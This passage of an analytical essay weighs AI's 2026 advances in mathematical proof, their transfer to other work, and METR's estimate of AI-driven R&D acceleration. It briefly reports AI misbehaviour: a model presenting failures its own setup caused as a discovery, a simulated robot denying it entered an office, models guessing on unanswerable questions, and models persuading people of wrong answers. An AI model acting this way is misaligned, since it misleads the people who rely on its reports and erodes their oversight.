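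Sumner's main contribution was therefore persistence, which Claude lacked but a very simple program could supply. This is good evidence that AI can find a new, publishable result in a hard field without expert direction. The evidence about the hypothesis is much weaker. Claude failed without an expert in August and succeeded with one in November, but the expert wasn't the only difference. The model may have improved, and OpenAI's determinant, the first entry in Alpöge's timeline, didn't appear until October.

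Claude also recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, did so, and two outside experts then examined the paper.

### 4,000 problems and a single prompt

OpenAI's October release relied on trying many problems with little guidance on each. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems. Williams gives 706 significant results, while Torres (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta figure of 377. The counts probably differ because some are of papers and others of problems.

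The success rate was

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9.3%,

or about one problem in eleven. That includes partial progress, so the rate for full solutions is lower.

This is the year's most important result on the question of independence. If research mathematics required a person to suggest the approach, the success rate from a single prompt would be close to zero. In most of these cases, a person chose the problem and the model did the rest. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, briefly considered the release the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics, until Alpöge's announcement rivaled it.

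But someone who wanted one particular problem solved would probably have been disappointed. OpenAI could accept failing ten times out of eleven because any success was welcome, and the problems the model solved were presumably the ones that suited it. Asking eleven times about the same problem would not necessarily help, since the model might fail in the same way each time. An expert's guidance helps most when someone cares about a specific hard question, as Alpöge did.

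A system that fails often needs extremely accurate checking before anyone can rely on its results, even if it produces them without help. The model made no reported progress on roughly 3,600 problems. Suppose, as a worst case, that it had written a convincing false proof for every one of them, and that a reviewer caught 99%. About 36 false proofs would get through. Alongside the 372 genuine successes, they would make up nearly 9% of the apparent successes.

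OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). That is only 0.4% of the 722, but it includes only errors found within a day. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, and nearly 400 did not, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres notes that when the Xena post appeared in November, many of the results had not yet undergone all the tests that the Riemann proof later passed.

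People make such mistakes too, so long arguments need checking whoever writes them. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician posted a draft proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page document that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Some of those objections may be wrong, since Persiflage finds that ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

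### A known proof and a new counterexample

Some of the year's achievements required sustained work more than discovery. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had translated the whole proof into a form a computer could check. Dozens of AI agents did so in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

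The result is evidence that AI can take on much of the labour of a large project, but not that it can do without human ideas, because people had supplied the entire strategy decades earlier. One person directed a job far too large for one person to do or even read, which was possible because Lean could check the pieces. In a field without such a checker, the researcher would have had to trust the agents or hire many reviewers.

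The invariant subspace problem is closer to the opposite case. A linear operator moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions (more than one), every operator maps at least one line into itself, which is an example of an invariant subspace. The old question was whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, also has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

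On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Because the paper is so short, experts can follow the reasoning themselves and don't have to rely on the software alone, as they still do for the Riemann proof.

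### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had found that such a flow can develop one.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were working on a rival proof and had just released results on several related equations, including one for fluids without viscosity under a smooth external force. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called that work a remarkable achievement. He added that the two had to release it far earlier than planned because of "external events", and that their arguments contained significant AI input. Tao also noted in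 *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that they were building on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

OpenAI denied the accusation of plagiarism that Hiltzik described. According to Williams, the company was also criticized for allegedly bullying Alpöge and Buckmaster. Yet *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster called the episode "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", so someone can complain about credit without doubting what AI can do. OpenAI names no human authors on such work. When Quanta asked about a different paper, a spokesperson said it was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI".

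Both teams used AI heavily, so this is largely an argument between people, but it still matters for measuring how independently AI works. If a model has learned from a team's unpublished ideas, a result from a single prompt may look unguided even though people supplied the approach earlier, perhaps unintentionally. An outsider would need to know what was in the training data to rule that out.

The checking was also less complete than it first seemed. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to its written one. A valid Lean proof guarantees only the formal theorem, so somebody still has to compare it with the written proof. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, also making heavy use of AI, announced a stronger solution with no external force.

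Authorship is a poor guide to who did what in any of these cases. Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its papers, Google DeepMind still names its researchers, and OpenAI signs as a company, which doesn't show who had the idea. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for people. David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for errors and answering questions afterwards. A model can now do the first two, but it can't be embarrassed by a mistake.

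### Whether anyone has to understand the proof

In all six cases, people or their companies chose the problems, paid for the computing and decided what to publish. Mathematicians had posed the questions, and the models had learned from centuries of human work. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, made this last point about an earlier OpenAI result, the disproof of a conjecture in geometry. Quanta quotes him as saying that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

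The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think OpenAI produced an answer to Navier–Stokes but not a solution, because a real solution has to be both logical and intelligible. A *logical* proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct a very long logical proof without understanding the ideas behind it, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

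They don't think understanding can replace rigour. They cite William Thurston's work on geometry, which critics once used as an example of a major insight that held back a field because the proofs were incomplete. They reject the idea that mathematics is only problem-solving, because mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant subjects and teach.

De Toffoli and Duede also argue, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that somebody who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on another person's word. With 17 million lines of Lean, they say, nearly everybody must take the checkers' word for it. That is true, although they acknowledge that few mathematicians have checked every long proof they rely on.

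Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could "contaminate" it by removing the incentive to work on it and leaving no methods that anyone could use. Tao wrote that solving the problem would barely change weather forecasting, because engineers already know how well their simulations work, and that much of its value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three AI-assisted results that appeared on 20 November by how "digested" they were. The Riemann proof came last, though Tao thought it helped to have a human author who could explain it.

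Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited to release the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage asks whether Alpöge was supposed to throw the proof in the trash, and thinks that the work of understanding the hypothesis can now begin.

This work has hardly started. Rubinstein and three AI systems have written a 265-page guide to the proof, but it covers only the zeta function. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, all of which it leaves for later. On 23 November, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

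De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematicians want, and whether an unreadable proof deserves the word "solution" is partly a matter of definition. For the dispute about dependence, what matters is whether AI needs people to understand one result before it can produce the next. The theorem's truth clearly doesn't require it. Using the theorem doesn't always require it either. Maier reports that volunteers combined the Riemann proof with an existing piece of Lean code and obtained Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of the divisors of a number n:

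σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n > 5040,

where σ(n) is that sum and γ ≈ 0.577 is a constant. Mathematicians already knew that this statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The software didn't need anybody to understand why the hypothesis is true in order to derive it.

It is harder to say how much discovery depends on human understanding. The Riemann proof began with an idea from OpenAI's October release that a mathematician knew how to develop, which suggests that human understanding still speeds up discovery. But Claude also proposed ideas that Alpöge had not thought of, in areas he had not mastered. Human understanding is therefore essential to the value mathematics has for people and useful for finding new results, but no longer necessary for all of them. Critics who want to show that AI depends on people need evidence from discovery, since a machine can keep producing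 theorems whether or not people value them.

### What would settle it

Anthropic's account of the August run is a good example of the first kind of evidence, a published record of what people told the system. A similar record of Alpöge's six weeks would show how often he proposed a method, corrected an error or simply told Claude to continue. The raw logs would be better still, because Claude wrote the August account and Anthropic hasn't verified the mathematics in it. Such records would also help with the Navier–Stokes dispute, but only if OpenAI disclosed what its model had learned from other people's work.

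Even a complete log can't show what would have happened without the expert. To find out, a company would have to rerun the problem with the same model and computing budget, but replace the mathematician with someone who could only send encouragement. The model would need to have finished training before the proof came out and have no internet access. Otherwise, it might already know the proof or look it up. The company would also have to test many problems. If a model failed on all of 20 problems that it had previously solved with an expert, its true success rate without one could still be as high as about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

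The most informative version of the test would add the expert's hints one at a time. In the Riemann case, Claude would get only the statement of the hypothesis on the first run, then also OpenAI's determinant on the second, and Alpöge's toy setting on the third. If Claude succeeded on the first run, Marcus would be wrong about this proof. If it succeeded only on the third, he would be right, and researchers would know which human idea Claude had been unable to supply. Repeating the test on each new model would show how quickly models were coming to need fewer hints, at least in a field where a machine can check the answer.

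## Whether success in mathematics carries over to other work

The theorems AI proved in 2026 matter to the extinction debate mainly as evidence of what else AI can do. Programs can check mathematical proofs, an advantage AI lacks in most other work. Critics conclude from this that the success will stay largely within mathematics, while Yudkowsky expects it to spread to everything that people can test.

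### How a proof checker helps

A proof checker such as Lean helps with both *search*, when a system is working on a particular problem, and *training*, when a company is improving the model, and both rely on the same loop.

1. The system receives a statement to prove, written in Lean's formal language.
2. It writes many attempts, each of which may be a full proof or only the next few steps.
3. Lean accepts the attempts in which every step follows and reports where the others went wrong.
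4. In search, the system repairs or drops the failures and builds on whatever passed. It can also split a long proof into smaller statements, called lemmas, and prove them separately.
5. In training, the company's software adjusts the model so that the kinds of steps that led to accepted proofs become more likely. The improved model then attempts harder statements.

Search works well because wrong attempts cost so little. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

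1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is more than 99%. The real chance is lower, because the attempts aren't fully independent. Someone or something must also reliably identify the correct proof. A person who spent an hour reading each attempt would need about three months of full-time work to check all 500.

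The verdicts used in training also have to be right. A model can learn to persuade people of wrong answers, as in the experiment Bengio and colleagues described, but it can't get Lean to accept a false step. However, Lean checks only the formal statement. In November, Anthropic published a proof of a 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the informal claims, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

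### Why mathematics might be an exception

Marcus argues that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and its library, Mathlib, and that a field like medicine has nothing comparable. Mathlib is specialised for mathematics and presumably of little value for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics. He also quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't "help you negotiate a contract better". In 2024, Marcus predicted that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

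This reasoning underlies his comparison with Deep Blue, whose victory he describes as a special-purpose use of brute force. Chess and formal proof both have exact rules, so a machine can try a huge number of moves and find which ones work. But Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and controls robots. People can test directly how well Claude does those things, without relying on an analogy.

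Marcus may also overstate what Lean contributed to the discovery. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he and Claude discovered a proof and "have also formalized the arguments", which suggests that the formalization was a separate step. Lean was essential for anyone to trust an argument of 250,000 pages, but it is less clear how much it helped Claude find the ideas.

The astrophysicist Adam Frank made a related case in October, before the Riemann proof. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) points out that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. He calls the results a real achievement, but argues that mathematics was bound to suit machines that are good at applying formal rules. Other sciences study things like planets, living creatures and societies, which people must observe before they can explain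 them, because nobody can derive them from axioms.

Frank is right about the problems and their history, so the results are limited evidence about whether AI can choose its own research questions. But that doesn't mean AI can succeed only in mathematics. New employees also receive an assignment and access to the files, and we don't usually think less of their work because of it.

His point about experiments is stronger. He writes that AI can't anticipate what new experiments will show, but neither can people, which is why people run experiments. The important difference from mathematics is that an experiment may take weeks to produce a result and can be expensive, so a system gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

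Biology already has an example of this slower loop. According to *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026), OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2, about 11%, attached to their intended targets. The 287 failures did little harm because the laboratory could tell which proteins worked. But attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, and the later tests in patients take years.

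Theoretical physics can be harder to check than either. VentureBeat describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, wrote with GPT-6 Astra. The work used about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The proposed theory reproduces some established results, including a formula for the entropy of black holes. A proof checker could confirm that the equations follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe nature. Physicists are still arguing over whether the theory is right, so the paper can't yet count as a success for AI, though it may turn out to be a great one.

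### How much of the world people can test

Yudkowsky draws a much more worrying conclusion from the same feature of mathematics. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the company's uranium isn't immediately deadly, but the same production line might soon make something that is.

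The comparison is more alarming than it first sounds, because enriching uranium to 15% takes more than four fifths of the work of reaching 90%. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope that bombs need, and most of the work of removing the rest is done while that concentration is still low. But engineers know that the centrifuges that get uranium to 15% can also get it to 90%, whereas nobody knows whether the methods that produced a proof will work as well elsewhere. The analogy holds only if they will, which Marcus disputes.

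Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that checking matters a lot, but they disagree about how much important work can be checked the way mathematics can. Yudkowsky thinks the work of making better AI can be. However, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found that agents trying to invent a new training technique achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-made one.

Breaking into computers is also easy to test, since an intruder either gets in or doesn't. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March on the research group Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171 by October. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Still, even if AI systems were limited to work that can be checked, that would be little comfort if such work included some of the most dangerous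 skills.

Games are further evidence that AI's success extends beyond mathematics when the outcome is clear. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into an unfamiliar turn-based world without instructions, so the agent must explore and work out the goal. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did this partly by turning what it saw into logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them.

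However, AI systems don't always succeed at tasks with clear outcomes. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, a player makes a long series of decisions and then wins or loses. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

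### Office work and long projects

Epoch AI tested models on work without a clear winning condition by trying to automate its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

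Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models' work by the standards they would apply to a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that called for judgment.

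In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' answers that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. This could have happened even if all its code was correct. GPT-6 Astra needed to consider whether its own setup had caused the surprising result, which is much harder for a program to check than whether code has errors.

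Epoch repeated the assessment in November with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its general capabilities index. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested met the standard for an employee.

A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. Suppose a piece of work is usable only if it meets all 20 of its requirements. If a model meets each one independently with probability q, it succeeds with probability q^20, which is about 0.02% when q is 65%, 36% when q is 95% and 82% when q is 99%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how AI could improve for a long time without replacing anybody and then take over a task quite quickly. Epoch has already seen this happen once. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1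 usually gets it right in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an earlier version of the experiment from February, Anson Ho tried to hand over his work to AI models. They failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

Longer projects give models more opportunities to go wrong. R&D World describes an experiment in which agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. Their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject".

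The evidence on paid remote work is older. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Models have improved so much since GPT-5 that these rates are no longer a good measure of what AI can do, but the reasons for failure are still informative. In about 46% of the failures, the work was below professional quality, and in another 36% it was incomplete or malformed.

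AI does better when a computer task has a definite end, such as filling in a form or updating a customer's record. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Robots

Marcus is probably right that Mathlib is of little use in robotics, but general-purpose models are improving there anyway. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system can complete at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the following three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's rankings, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

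The results are still very uneven. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models combined made 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher and got only five dishes into the rack. No model put any laundry in the washing machine.

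Such scores also depend on how the testers connect the model to the robot. In August, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

Good behaviour may carry over less well than skill. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written scenarios and then as a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

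The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the rates don't predict how often robots would do such things in real homes. But a company that tested its models only in writing would have missed the problem. Haiku's mistake also shows that a system can be dangerous in a new setting because its abilities *don't* carry over.

### Guessing and unfinished software

Guessing is fairly harmless when a proof checker rejects the wrong guesses. In other work, people often have to rely on a model to decline to answer when it would otherwise be guessing. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions that they can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), it put GPT-6.2 Astra's rate at 59%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), it gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini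 4 Argon.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 59% of the rest and gets those guesses wrong, so about 24 of its 84 answers, or 28%, are false. The other guesses on only 4% of the rest, so fewer than 3% of its answers are false. The first model needs far more human checking, even though both give the same number of correct answers. Real models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable.

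In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match the extra activity.

Amdahl's law, the rule about slow steps that Clark mentioned, could reconcile the two figures. If AI made coding 2.8 times as fast and changed nothing else, releases would rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. This calculation uses activity as a measure of speed, which may be wrong because some of the extra code could be useless. But it shows how AI could be very good at writing code without making finished software appear much faster, since somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

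### Why the gaps exist

AI may be unable to do the remaining work, it may lack feedback on whether the work is good, or organisations may be slow to hand the work over. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Models fail even with clear goals, many attempts and detailed corrections | Models succeed once someone tells them what is wrong |
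| Missing feedback | Models do best where checking is quick and reliable, and improve when someone builds a better test | Models stay poor at easily checked work after plenty of training on it |
| Slow organisations | Models pass realistic tests long before companies produce more | Models fail the same work when testers take the organisation out of the way |

Organisational delays can explain part of the gap between code and releases, because a company may take years to reorganise its work around a faster way of programming. They can't explain Epoch's results, because the models had the access they needed and no manager or colleague was holding them up.

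Missing feedback fits the general pattern of AI systems doing better at mathematics than at tasks that require judgment, but it doesn't explain everything. Software is one of the easiest kinds of work to test, yet success in mathematics doesn't carry over neatly to it. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering.

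The laundry and the rejected papers suggest missing ability, since anyone can see whether a shirt is in the washing machine, and the research agents received reviewers' comments but couldn't make good use of them. But an ability may be missing because a model had too little feedback during training. Feedback can also come from sources other than an automatic checker such as Lean. Scientific American describes how robots learn household tasks from recordings of somebody operating them by remote control hundreds of times, though this method requires people to supply the examples.

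The explanations also differ in how long they imply AI will need people. If models lack an ability, the next model could have it. If they lack feedback, they could need people until someone builds a good test for each field, or until models can judge their own work reliably. Slow organisations could delay AI's wider effects, but they don't protect against a system that is already acting outside anyone's control.

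Epoch's tasks could help to separate the explanations if researchers varied the conditions.

- **More attempts.** The model would submit its work, see which requirements it had missed and try again, up to 20 times. New graders would judge the final version, in case the model had learned to please the old ones. A sharp rise in the pass rate would mean that the model had the ability but lacked feedback while working.
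- **Training on one kind of work.** A company would train a model on thousands of graded graphics, then test it on both graphic design and the design of experiments. If only its graphics improved, that would support Marcus, because every field would need its own source of feedback. If its experiments improved too, Yudkowsky's limit of "anything you can definitely test" would be too cautious.
- **Time to hand over.** Researchers would record when a model first met the standard for a task and when the staff stopped doing that task themselves. A long delay would point to the organisation, provided that the model kept meeting the standard in everyday use.

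## How far AI research still needs people

Research on AI itself matters more to the timing of extinction scenarios than any other kind of work. Continued weakness at graphic design, for example, would have little effect on anything else. But if AI can do AI research without people, it can start working on its remaining weaknesses, including design, at a pace that doesn't depend on human working hours. Useful laboratory assistants are therefore not enough for recursive self-improvement, which requires that people no longer limit the pace of research.

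### Two calculations

Amdahl's law, which showed what companies gain by removing human steps, also caps what faster AI can add while those steps remain. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as before, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With f = 0.8 and s = 10, that is about 3.6, and even infinitely fast AI could raise it only to 5.

Whether progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the remaining fifth is a separate matter. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of computers is fixed. If researchers double the efficiency of the software, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. But the easy discoveries tend to come first. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

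2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress fades. If r is 1, the pace is steady. If r is 2, every doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research effort yields more than a doubling of software efficiency.

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than two years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but the formula doesn't show when.

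Both calculations leave out a lot. The first treats the list of tasks as fixed, but AI makes coding easier, which lets researchers try things they otherwise wouldn't, and checking AI's work adds new tasks. The second treats AI researchers as the only input, but research also requires computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour grows, r has to exceed 2. That threshold could be lower if better software also reduced the computing power each experiment needs. Neither calculation distinguishes efficiency from ability, and a company that learns to train the same model at half the cost hasn't necessarily learned how to give a model better judgment.

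### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with combined hours equal to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

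The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

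METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

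The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The benchmarks also measure the kind of work AI already does best, and Anthropic's models are close to the top of many of them.

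Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The 1.9 is the part of the case METR was allowed to publish, so readers mostly have to trust METR about the 80%.

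There are some reasons to trust it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR also did more than repeat Anthropic's public position. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document stated this with less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

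The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. The estimate is about two, and values on both sides are plausible, so nobody can say for certain whether Cotra or Anthropic is right. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

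The acceleration surprised many people who follow AI closely, partly because it is hard to see from outside. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Scores from unreleased models rule out a single jump with no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at released models can argue for that explanation.

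Anthropic's research still needed people even though its pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR found that AI could not yet make major advances by itself in the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Critics who say the research still depends on people and forecasters who say it is speeding up are therefore both right about Anthropic.

### How much faster the researchers are

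Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She argues that researchers would have to get far more than twice as much done to double overall progress.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to supply half of all progress, they now have to arrive three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
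2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase needed today is larger still. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, which is much better than giving each one ten colleagues who get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure.

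The result depends mostly on the second step. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same reasoning would give about three to five instead of four to nine. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and the formula for partly automated work is a reason to think it may be high. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's report that by August Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Even if this 26% now took no time, people would have to do the other 74% at 7.4 times their old speed for the whole to run ten times as fast. That isn't impossible, since Claude also helps with the work that people lead, but it is a large speedup to expect from assistance alone.

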